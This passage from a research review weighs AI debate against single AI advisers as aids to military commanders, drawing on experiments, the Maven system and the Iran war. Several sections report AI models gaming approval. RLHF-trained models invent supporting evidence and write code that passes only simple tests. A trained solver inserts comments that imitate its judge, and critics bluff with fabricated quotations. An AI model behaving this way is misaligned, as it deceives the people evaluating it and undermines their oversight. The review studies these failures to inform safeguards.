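| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

Debate corrected wrong answers no more often than consultancy did. Its whole advantage was that judges kept right answers more often. A likely reason is that a debate always includes someone defending the judge's first answer, which helps a judge who is right but makes a mistaken judge harder to correct. In Rahman's consultancies, a truthful consultant who contradicted a mistaken judge corrected the judge 75% of the time, whereas debates corrected mistaken judges 45% of the time.

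In Carro's study, judges' first answers were right less than half the time overall, so many of the right ones must have been lucky guesses. Whether judges kept or lost those guesses is weak evidence about whether debate protects knowledge. Rahman's judges were right more than 60% of the time at the start, so their result is better evidence that it does.

### How much of the gain is only movement towards a coin flip?

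A gain that starts at 41.3% is suspicious, because people who dropped their opinions and guessed would rise to 50%, which would account for 8.7 of the 16.3 points. The final figure, 53 right out of 92, is also not clearly better than guessing, since with so few judges the true rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 67%. Participants with a false general belief went from 20.0% to 44.4% correct, so they were still wrong more often than right after the debate.

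Even so, guessing does not explain who changed their minds. Of the 23 people who switched, 19 moved to the right answer. If right and wrong judges had been equally likely to switch, about 13 or 14 would have moved to the right answer, and a split as uneven as the real one would occur by chance only once or twice in a hundred such studies. Participants whose general belief was true also improved, from 61.7% to 70.2%, which took them further from 50%, but only eight of them switched, six to the right answer and two away from it. Rahman's debate judges began at 63.2%, so a drift towards 50% cannot explain any of their gain.

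Carro's study does not establish that debate beat consultancy for human judges. Carro and colleagues report a significant gain within debate and none within consultancy, which is not the same as a significant difference between the two. They don't compare the two directly for human judges, but their appendix has the numbers to do so. Final accuracy was 8.9 points higher after debate, with a plausible range from 6 points lower to 24 points higher, and a standard test gives p of about 0.25.

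The raw gap slightly understates debate's lead, because the debate group contained more people with false beliefs. Debate led by 12 points among judges with grounded beliefs and by 10 among those with false ones, close to the ten-point gaps in the earlier experiments. The average of these two leads is still not statistically significant (p of about 0.14), and a study would need nearly 400 judges for each procedure to have a good chance of confirming a gap of that size. The debate group did improve more than the other group (p of about 0.03), but it started ten points lower and had more room to improve.

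Debate judges only read a transcript, while consultancy judges chatted with the consultant. Debate judges also earned more, averaging £16.93 an hour compared with £11.48 for consultancy judges. Nobody has shown that these differences affected the results, but better-paid people may have read more carefully.

Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one about the same technology. They were right 58.4% of the time, against 50.6% on the first question. The researchers take this as a sign that the correction spread to related matters, but 58.4% is not significantly better than guessing. Among people who began with a true general belief, accuracy fell from 73.2% to 70.7%.

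### AI judges with assigned beliefs

A headquarters short of time might let an AI system judge the debate and report the winner. Carro's group also tested AI judges, which behaved differently from the human judges.

With no assigned belief, Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model weaker than the debaters, answered 85% of questions correctly before debate, probably because its training data included the facts. Debate lowered its accuracy to 79%, and consultancy lowered it from 84% to 77%. The researchers then told the model to judge as someone with a general belief, which was true in half the cases and false in the rest. Debate raised accuracy from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and lowered it from 13% to 8% when it was false. By contrast, debate had more than doubled the accuracy of people with false beliefs.

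Results for other models varied. When assigned a false belief, GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. The order of the arguments badly affected some small open models. Llama-3.1-8B, with no assigned belief, was right 83% of the time when the correct side came first and 42% when it came second.

These results may reflect the models' obedience to instructions more than their open-mindedness. The models were told to answer from the assigned belief and also to revise it if the debate gave them good reason, and a model could reasonably give more weight to the first instruction. Rahman and colleagues used similar instructions and reached a much more encouraging conclusion. When GPT-4o played the role of their human judges, with the same backgrounds and opinions, it was right 77% to 79% of the time after debate. The people themselves were right 70% of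 the time, as was GPT-4o without a role. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ in how far the assigned belief overrode what the model already knew.

AI judges can also fail when both sides are wrong, a case that neither study of human judges included. Elasky and Nakasako had two models each propose and defend a solution to the same problem. When both solutions were wrong, an AI judge reached the correct verdict 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after the same models spoke without answering each other. They attribute this to the judge assuming that one of two confident debaters must be right. In debate's favor, *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that a full consultancy led AI judges into false agreement much more often than either a debate or a consultant's opening statement alone.

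An AI judge that has the commander's orders among its instructions is in a position much like that of Claude Sonnet 4 with an assigned belief. If the orders rest on a mistake, the model may treat the mistake as an instruction to follow. Nobody appears to have tested this with military orders, but a headquarters staff could easily do so by running the same debate with and without the orders and checking whether the verdict changes.

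### A commander who has already stated an intent

A commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation it should bring about, which the staff use to plan. Suppose the commander in the river-crossing example has announced that the brigade will cross in the north, and is 85% sure of the choice. The confident judges in Rahman's study are the closest match in the data. Those who were right before the debate usually stayed right afterwards, and those who were wrong stayed wrong two times out of three.

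The figure for a mistaken commander is probably worse than in these experiments. The judges typed their first answer into a web page and lost nothing by changing it. A commander who reverses an announced decision discards hours of staff work and has to explain why to the people who did it. This is an inference, because neither study included anyone who had committed to an answer in public or faced consequences for the result.

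The advisers may also behave differently. In both studies of human judges, the debaters had no information about the judge's beliefs, whereas a planning system given the commander's intent would. When Rahman's group gave debaters information about AI judges, accuracy rose by about one point. That is mildly reassuring about GPT-4o, which had no incentive to please anyone, but a system trained to win users' approval might argue less forcefully against the commander's view.

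In Rahman's study, an adviser who argued against a judge's correct answer talked the judge out of it half the time. A persuasive red team or AI critic could likewise talk a commander out of a sound plan if no one argues the other side. The remedy is to add a defender who can answer the critic in front of the commander.

The timing of the debate matters at least as much. Debate helped judges most when they were still unsure, so the staff should hold it before the commander announces an intent, while changing course is still easy. If that is impossible, the commander can write down a preferred option and a confidence level before reading the debate. A staff that kept these notes through a season of exercises would learn whether debates were changing its commander's mind, and whether for the better.

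## Does a more persuasive AI leave judges better or worse informed?

The answer depends mostly on whether the AI has an opponent. When researchers made AI debaters more persuasive, AI judges usually became more accurate, and one small test suggests the same is true of human judges. Making a lone adviser more persuasive lowered judges' accuracy or left it unchanged, and people who had a few minutes to check its answers accepted many more wrong ones. However, experiments from 2026 found that an opponent can also learn to win by exploiting the judge.

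This matters to a commander because if a company trains a planning tool on officers' ratings of its plans, the tool will get better at pleasing officers, but its plans may not improve.

### Measuring persuasion without an answer key

Khan and colleagues measured a debater's persuasiveness by its win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer. They chose this measure because it doesn't require an answer key, so it would still work on questions nobody can answer. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, the researchers had each pair of debaters swap sides and averaged the two results.

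They then converted win rates into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Only the difference between ratings matters, so the researchers set the zero point at the rating of Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, when it wrote a single draft of each argument. GPT-4-Turbo, picking the best of 16 drafts, was rated 141, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, also picking from 16, was rated −60. With that 201-point gap, GPT-4-Turbo should win 1/(1 + 10^(−201/400)), or about 76%, of their debates. Against Claude 2.1 picking from four drafts, rated 79, it should win only 59%.

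Khan's group made debaters more persuasive mainly by having them write more drafts, from which a model picked the most persuasive. Like the judge, this model could not see the story. More drafts usually helped, though GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving beyond 16. Having a model criticise each draft so that the debater could revise it worked less well.

### Why the trends run in opposite directions

The researchers needed the answer key only to find out whether persuasion helped the judge. They rated 20 debaters in a tournament, then had each one debate a copy of itself on new questions while GPT-4-Turbo judged. The higher a debater's rating, the more often the judge chose the right answer. Two other AI judges showed the same trend. Debaters were also more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters.

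With consultants, however, choosing among more drafts improved the case for wrong answers more than the case for right ones, and the AI judge's accuracy fell.

The Elo formula helps explain the difference. Suppose a model has a rating of 100 when it defends the right answer and 0 when it defends the wrong one. If it debates a copy of itself, the judge should be right 64% of the time. If the model then learns to sound more confident, and this adds 100 points to both ratings, the gap stays the same and so does the judge's accuracy. If the model instead learns to find better evidence, its rating should rise more when it defends the right answer, because the story contains more evidence for the truth. Ratings of 250 and 50, for example, would raise the judge's accuracy to 76%.

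In consultancy, no opponent offsets the consultant's persuasiveness. If a consultant argues for the right answer half the time, and convinces the judge with probability a when it does and b when it argues for the wrong one, the judge's accuracy is (a + 1 − b)/2. A consultant who convinces the judge in 90% of sessions when arguing for the right answer and 40% when arguing for the wrong one leaves the judge 75% accurate. If those figures rise to 98% and 80%, accuracy drops to 59%. If the consultant always convinces the judge, accuracy is 50%.

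Khan and colleagues added that last point to their data when they drew the trend line for consultancy, so part of the line's slope comes from arithmetic. Their AI judge also agreed with consultants unusually often. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, it sided with the strongest ones more than 90% of the time. In that paper's own experiments, more persuasive consultants neither lowered nor raised the accuracy of a judge trained to expect the consultant to be wrong half the time.

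The differences between stronger and weaker debaters fit the explanation about evidence. The stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotes, while the weaker ones were more likely to invent passages. In a separate test with AI judges, Khan's group found that the judges' accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote, and rose when they could quote but not argue.

### The test with human judges

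All the trends so far come from AI judges. The only direct test with people came in January 2024, after the main experiment, when Khan's group gave human judges 32 new questions and two weaker advisers, Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo (rated −60). The judges made 519 judgements across debate and consultancy. People were less accurate when judging these debates than in any of the group's experiments with GPT-4 models. Both weaker models were also less convincing as consultants.

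This is only weak evidence that stronger debaters help human judges. The questions differed from those in the main experiment, and GPT-4-Turbo differs from the other two models in more than persuasiveness, since it probably also understood the stories better.

The ratings were also a poor predictor of how well people judged debates. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were 139 points apart, yet human judges did about equally well with both. GPT-4-Turbo was only 62 points above Claude 2.1, and people did clearly better with it. Khan and colleagues conclude that different things persuade people and AI models.

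In the group's experiments with GPT-4 models, people judging static debates were about as accurate when the debaters used the best of 16 drafts as when they wrote only one. The results from human judges therefore favour using a better model, but they do not show that selecting a model's arguments for persuasiveness makes people more accurate. The downward trend in accuracy for consultants comes only from experiments with AI judges.

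### Training on human approval

The evidence about people is stronger for lone advisers, though it is two years old and comes from small models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for approval instead of for being right. One model answered questions about long passages from QuALITY, the dataset behind the hidden-story experiments, and argued for its answers. Another wrote computer programs.

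Collecting human ratings throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used automatic substitutes. For the reading questions, they trained one substitute on people's verdicts from Khan's experiments and another on ratings from a public website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests, because they had noticed that people usually check a program with a couple of simple tests.

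People then evaluated the models' work from before and after this training, without being told which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question and, unlike Khan's judges, could see the passage. Ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes for each program and could run it and write their own tests.

| Task and source of approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after | All evaluations that were mistaken, before → after |
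|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

People accepted wrong answers 24.1 percentage points more often in the first reading test and wrong programs 18.3 points more often. The models had barely become more accurate. In the first reading test, people were mistaken 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

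The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence, picked passages that suited its answer and stopped contradicting itself. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the kind of simple test people tend to write. The evaluators were still careful. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540.

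Human approval was a bad training target even though the people giving it were trying to be accurate. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the correct answers instead, the models improved at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

The experiment had no opponent who could have pointed out an invented passage. It also had no version with a longer time limit, so it cannot show how much of the damage haste caused. But its evaluators resemble a headquarters staff more than Khan's judges do, because they had the source in front of them and too little time to read it properly.

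### Persuasive advisers and false claims

Much larger experiments have since measured how accurate persuasive AI is, using political opinions instead of questions with right answers. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in Britain talk to one of 19 AI models about issues such as healthcare and immigration. They measured persuasion as the change in people's agreement with a policy, on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with people who had no such conversation. They also used an AI system with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

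The most persuasive of eight strategies was to give people facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. However, the facts were less reliable. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed this strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it followed others.

Hackenburg's group also used a version of Khan's method, in which a second model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. With open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. But in Khan's debates, where debaters faced an opponent and software checked their quotes, the same kind of selection was associated with better use of evidence.

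The most persuasive combination of model and methods made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, with 16.0% inaccurate. A person talking to the most persuasive combination therefore heard six or seven false claims instead of about one, but also heard roughly three times as many true claims as average.

People seem to respond to the quantity of apparent evidence rather than to false claims in particular, but a model that produces more apparent evidence also makes more mistakes. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the whole study, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims.

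Hackenburg and colleagues checked the models' claims but did not test what people knew afterwards. They found that more persuasive AI gave people less reliable information, which probably left them worse informed, though the study does not prove that it did. The number of claims is also a problem for a commander, because a staff with ten minutes cannot check 22 claims or tell which six or seven are false unless somebody points them out.

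### Training models to win debates

Training can teach a model new arguments, including new ways of misleading the judge, while choosing among drafts can only bring out arguments it already produces. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was the first study to find that training debaters to win made a judge more accurate. The debater was Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human judges' verdicts from Michael's and Khan's experiments. As in those experiments, the judge could not see the story.

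At each turn the debater wrote two speeches, and the researchers played out the rest of the debate from each. Without using the answer key, they trained the debater to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. The debater won 31% of its rounds against other versions of itself at the start and 67% by the end. The judge's accuracy on 433 questions rose by four percentage points. Consultants trained in the same way convinced the judge 50% of the time instead of 36%, but the judge was no more accurate.

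The debaters had learned to quote almost twice as much of the story. The consultants quoted less, and their second speech mostly repeated passages from the first. The debaters that had done best with the first judge also did best with a different AI judge. This was much less true of the consultants, which suggests that they had learned tricks that worked on one particular judge. An adviser trained for months on one headquarters' ratings could learn such tricks too, although nobody seems to have tested this on people.

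Two years later, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran a more demanding test. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. (RLAIF is like RLHF, except that an AI judge gives the approval. Reward hacking means earning approval without doing the task well.) A weaker model judged whether each final answer was right. In the debate version, a copy of the model first criticised the solution, and this critic received a larger reward the more often the judge rejected the solution. As in red teaming, the critic did not have to defend a rival answer.

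Without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions while the solutions got worse. The model had learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the real answers. Accuracy then stayed near its peak, which is the more useful result. On problems without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy falls after its peak is hard to use safely.

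These results depended on a word limit. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues now think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless something restricts the players. They limited criticisms to between 50 and 150 words, and admit this can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

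They also describe a similar experiment, run by another group at about the same time, with worse results. Solutions improved, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge became easier to fool. The model could already solve most of the problems when training began. A critic that earns points only for rejections then has few real mistakes to find, which may push it towards inventing some.

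A headquarters could have the same problem. If most plans that reach the commander are sound, a system rewarded for finding faults will often have no real faults to report. Instructions did not solve this in Kenton's study, where one version of the critic was told to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions but rarely did so by late in training. Training should therefore reward a critic as much for endorsing a good plan as for exposing a bad one.

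### When persuasion should favour the truth

Persuasion should help the judge when the two debaters are about equally able, because skills that work for either side then cancel out. In the earlier example, a model had a rating of 100 when it defended the right answer and 0 when it defended the wrong one. If the wrong side had a model 100 points stronger, the ratings would be level and the judge would do no better than guessing. Kenton's group found signs of this in training, where using a ready-made critic that did not improve alongside the solver gave results no better than using no critic.

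A human red team arguing against an AI planner may not be an equal opponent. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. Each persuader had a text conversation with one member of the public at a time. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The AI remained more persuasive even after the debaters had eight hours of coaching, including practice against it.

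Much of the AI's advantage came from the length and speed of its replies. They averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than the coached debaters. The persuaders never faced each other, so applying this result to debate is an inference. Still, if an officer has to argue against an AI system in writing, a headquarters could take the simple precaution of giving both the same word limit and delivering the system's replies no faster than the officer can answer them.

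Evidence also helps judges only if someone can and does check it. Of the 16 judges who answered a questionnaire from Khan's group, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes. This served them well because software had marked which quotes were real. Wen's readers had no such marks, and some of them believed invented passages even though the text was on the screen.

How much the judge checks for itself also matters. In the two combinations of models where Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from a critic, the judge did much less of its own checking when there was a critic. An overworked staff might also check less, assuming that the critic had already done it.

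The evidence on rebuttal is mixed. Rebuttal was central to the 2018 proposal, but several experiments with AI judges found little benefit from it. In the 2024 training study, judges were as accurate after a single round of speeches, with no chance for either side to respond, as after two. Elasky's group removed the rebuttals from their debates and saw no measurable change. Most of the benefit seems to come from a good opening criticism.

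Kenton's group found an exception when they weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to bluff, inventing quotations from the solution, falsely accusing the solver of misreading the question, and putting its claims in capital letters. The judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply, which had made no difference with the normal judge, made the weakened judge more reliable and the solutions more accurate.

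So rebuttal may matter most when the judge cannot think a criticism through. A commander who has to decide at once could be in that position. But a language model with its reasoning turned off is only a rough stand-in for a hurried person, and none of these experiments varied how long human judges had. If the comparison holds, a headquarters short of time should shorten each side's speeches before it cuts the planner's reply to the critic.

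## How long does a commander have, and what does a deadline do to judgement?

Judging a debate of the kind researchers have tested takes about ten minutes. A commander choosing a plan usually has that long, but one deciding on a strike may not, and one facing an incoming missile certainly doesn't. The effect of haste on a judge is less clear. Experiments suggest that people with a single AI adviser rely more on its advice when short of time, but neither Michael's group nor Khan's compared hurried judges of debates with unhurried ones.

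### From several days to a few minutes

Under a US Army rule of thumb, a headquarters takes a third of the time before an operation for planning and leaves two-thirds to the units that must carry out the plan. If a brigade learns at noon that it must cross a river at six the next morning, the commander and staff have about six hours to choose a crossing and write the orders. Planning a larger operation can take days or weeks.

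Commanders have less time to strike targets that can move, because a launcher that has just fired may drive off within minutes. According to NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'*, finding and striking a target used to take up to 72 hours. In the American and Israeli war against Iran, which began in February 2026, it took a few hours, and the goal is to do it in minutes.

Commanders have the least time in missile defence. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a ballistic missile on the most efficient path over a distance R stays in the air for about √(2R/g) seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A missile fired from 300 kilometres away arrives in a little over four minutes, and one fired from 1,000 kilometres away in seven and a half. The defenders have less time, since their radar must find the missile and their interceptor must reach it.

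Khan's debates were limited to 900 words. Reading that many takes nearly four minutes at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute, and judging takes longer. Khan and colleagues report that annotators spent more than a thousand hours on the project's 6,476 human judgements, an average of more than nine minutes each. The sessions in Rahman's study of COVID-19 claims took about 11 minutes.

### Maven in the war against Iran

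AI has already sped up some military decisions. The main American tool for this is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence to find and rank targets. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to a Pentagon official's count reported by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

In a demonstration described in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), Maven took an observed threat, compared the available forces and presented a commander with options. It therefore acts as a single adviser, though it also chooses which option to recommend.

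Accounts differ on how much time AI saves. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that AI had cut processes from hours or days to seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that senior commanders received information in minutes that used to take hours or days. The figures probably describe different steps, since software can sort data in seconds but people still have to pass on the result and decide what to do. Cooper also insisted that people would always make the final decision to fire, as Europa Press' *EEUU confirma el uso de herramientas de Inteligencia Artificial* reported in March 2026.

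US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds on the first day and one every four minutes over the whole period. These averages don't show how long each decision took, because many people worked at once and may have approved some targets before the war. If twenty teams had shared the first day's targets evenly, each would have had about 29 minutes per target.

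Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, considers the time for reviewing intelligence far too short and expects mistakes as a result (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Critics at a Washington hearing in September raised a similar worry (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor writes that officials confirmed US involvement and that media reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so it is still unclear how much haste contributed.

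Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on preventing civilian casualties, told O'Connor that in his experience such casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He also said that AI which merely copies current practice can speed up the same error. An AI debate would include a challenger, but someone with authority over the strike would still need enough time to listen.

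### AI plans in under a minute

The US Air Force has tested AI on planning in a series of exercises called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In DASH 2, in August 2025, human teams and software worked out ways to strike a set of targets. The software took less than ten seconds to make a recommendation and produced 30 times as many options as the human-only teams, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

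Many of these plans would not have worked. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, although a single correction to its software would have raised that to more than 90%. At 70%, a batch of 6,000 plans would contain about 1,800 bad ones. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the exercises, told DefenseScoop that the software made errors about as often as people did. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* repeats a general's estimate that the software worked about 400 times faster.

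In DASH 3, AI took under a minute to plan, and 97% of the best system's plans were viable, according to initial results in the U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management*. People typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options were viable.

These times leave room for a debate. If the software writes two plans in a minute and a judge needs nine more to weigh the arguments, the headquarters still finishes well before a human planning team would. But the judge can hear only one or two debates in that time. Nine minutes on each of 300 options would take 45 hours, so the staff would have to trust the software to pick which plans to debate. In DASH 2, the software ranked its plans partly by the commander's intent. If that intent rests on a mistake, the two highest-ranked plans may share it, and the mistake may never come up in a debate between them.

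A debate is also less useful when the first adviser is usually right. In Michael's experiment, a single human adviser who was right about six times in seven would have served the judge as well as two opposing advisers. If a viable plan counts as a right answer, the best system in DASH 3 was right more often than that on the problems it was given, and the weaker system in DASH 2 was right less often. A headquarters would need to know which kind of system it had, and whether that system would stay as reliable against a real enemy.

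### Judges who stopped too soon

Michael and colleagues gave their judges no deadline, yet some judges stopped too early. In 25% of the roughly 24 human debates that ended in a wrong verdict (probably six debates), the judge stopped after one round. In another 8% (probably two debates), the judge switched sides and then stopped immediately. In consultancy, the figures were 8% and 4%, or about two cases and one case respectively.

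Both habits deprive the judge of the second adviser's rebuttal. After one round, neither debater had answered the other. A judge who switches sides and then stops has been convinced by an argument that the other debater has not had a chance to refute.

This doesn't prove that short debates cause mistakes. The researchers counted the mistakes that followed a single round, but the error rate also depends on how many correct verdicts followed one. Suppose 15 of the 154 human debates stopped after one round. Six mistakes would then mean that 40% of the short debates went wrong, compared with 13% of the others. If 40 debates stopped after one round, the figures would be 15% and 16%, so short debates would have gone wrong about as often as longer ones. Judges also chose when to stop, and they may have stopped soonest on the questions that looked easiest.

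The scoring rule was meant to prevent hasty verdicts. It deducted only 0.05 points for each extra round, which the researchers chose so that a judge who was 90% sure would gain from another round if it raised that confidence by just two percentage points. Judges still stopped early. Michael and colleagues suggest that another round took time and effort that the scoring did not account for. Delay does a commander much more harm, so the temptation to stop should be stronger.

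Letting the debaters decide when to finish did not work either. In pilot sessions where the judge asked no questions, debates ran until both debaters agreed to stop. This was often too soon, because honest debaters overestimated how clear their case was to someone who had not read the story.

A deadline that both advisers know about also lets a dishonest adviser save a false claim for the last speech, when nobody has time to answer it. Khan's judges did well despite a fixed limit of three rounds, but both sides wrote their speeches for each round at the same time, so neither could reply to the other's final speech.

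### When is another round worth the delay?

Michael's scoring rule, log₂(p) − 0.05t, can be turned into a rough guide to when a commander should stop listening. The first term measures information in bits, where p is the judge's final confidence in the right answer. A judge who goes from 50% to certainty about the right answer gains one bit. The second term subtracts 0.05 bits for each extra round.

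In human debates, judges gained an average of 0.09 bits a round and lost 0.05 to the scoring penalty, a net gain of 0.04. Over an average of 2.7 rounds, this comes to about 0.11 points, which is why those judges averaged −0.89 rather than the −1 they would have scored by answering 50% immediately. In the 2023 debates between copies of GPT-4, judges gained 0.00 bits a round, and in both kinds of consultancy only 0.01. These gains were smaller than the penalty, so each round lowered the judges' scores on average.

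The measure is misleading for AI debates, though. Judges chose correctly in 78% of them, so they must have learned something, but they scored badly because the formula heavily penalises confident mistakes. A judge who is right 78% of the time and always reports 95% confidence averages −1.01 before any time penalty, no better than reporting 50% throughout. If the same judge reported 78% confidence, the average would be −0.76. A commander who only needs to pick a plan could therefore have benefited from those debates, but one who used the same level of confidence to decide whether to send out a scout could have made a serious mistake.

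To apply the rule to a commander, we have to base the penalty for delay on battlefield conditions. Suppose a wrong plan always fails, and a right one becomes less likely to succeed the longer the commander waits. Another round of debate is then worth hearing if it raises the chance of choosing the right plan by enough to outweigh the drop in that plan's chance of success. The table gives the approximate break-even point for a commander whose stated confidence is accurate and who gains 0.09 bits of information from the round.

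| Confidence before the round | Confidence after it | Largest cut in the plan's chance of success worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68% | 26% |
| 80% | 84% | 5% |
| 90% | 93% | 3% |

In the river-crossing example, suppose the enemy is reinforcing the far bank, each minute of delay cuts the plan's chance of success by 1%, and a round of debate takes four minutes. Another round is worth the delay if the commander is undecided, and barely worth it if he or she is 80% sure. A commander who is 90% sure should give the order. If a round carried no information, as the scores for the GPT-4 debates suggest, waiting for one would only reduce the plan's chance of success.

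The 0.09 is an average over whole debates between skilled people. Opening statements may carry much of the information, in which case a third round is worth less than the table suggests. Commanders also have to judge how likely they are to be right. Michael's judges were overconfident when they felt nearly certain, so a commander like them would stop the debate too soon. Khan's judges assessed their own reliability better. In static debates, they gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

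### One or two rounds may be enough

Khan's group tested the number of rounds, but only with AI judges. They ran debates of up to six rounds between copies of GPT-4-Turbo, and the judges did best after one or two. A strong judge stayed about as accurate when the debate continued, but the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate after the second round. In consultancy, extra rounds helped, perhaps because repeated questions made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant.

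The researchers suggest that the result for debate arises because the wrong side becomes more persuasive as rounds continue. But in another of their tests, the model that chose among drafts found the wrong side's arguments less convincing in later rounds, although it read each draft beside a stock reply instead of a real opponent's speech. A simpler explanation is that weak models lose track of a long exchange. If so, the result might apply to a tired officer but would be little evidence about a rested one.

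Khan and colleagues still used three rounds with human judges, so that each debater had one round to criticise the other side and another to respond, and because they knew that Michael's judges had tended to stop too early. In a survey partway through the project, none of the 16 judges who replied said that they usually made up their minds after the first round, and 44% thought that more than three rounds would be useful. The extra rounds that judges wanted may not have made them more accurate.

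Shortening the speeches seems to do little harm to judges' accuracy. In one experiment, Khan's group gave human judges some debates with speeches of 80 to 110 words and others with speeches of 300 to 350 words. Accuracy in static debates stayed between 86% and 92% across all the group's experiments with GPT-4 models, so the shorter speeches can have lowered accuracy by at most six percentage points. Over three rounds, a short debate runs to about 570 words and a long one to about 1,950, so the short one takes nearly six minutes less to read.

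These results conflict with Michael's less than they seem to. Khan's AI judges read debates whose length the researchers had fixed, while Michael's human judges stopped when they felt ready. An AI judge may do well after one round because the opening speeches already contain the best evidence. A person who stops after one round may do badly because a strong first impression made the reply seem unnecessary. Commanders should worry mainly about stopping too early for that reason. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round whenever a judge wants to stop after the first or has just changed sides.

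### Working against a countdown

A deadline can also change how well people think in the time they have. Researchers have tested this mainly on people with a single AI adviser. They often measure automation bias, which is following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The staff judged 20 images without AI and then, at least two weeks later, the same images with an AI estimate on screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. The AI was a real system, accurate on about half of the images and often badly wrong on the rest.

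| Measure | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Movement towards the AI's estimate | 49% | 55% |
| Right decisions overturned by wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

The third row shows how far people moved from their own estimate towards the AI's. Someone who first said 20%, saw an AI estimate of 60% and settled on 42% had moved 22 of the 40 points, or 55%. People relied on the AI more when the countdown was running, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). Overall, the AI made their estimates more accurate, and it may have reduced the effect of the countdown.

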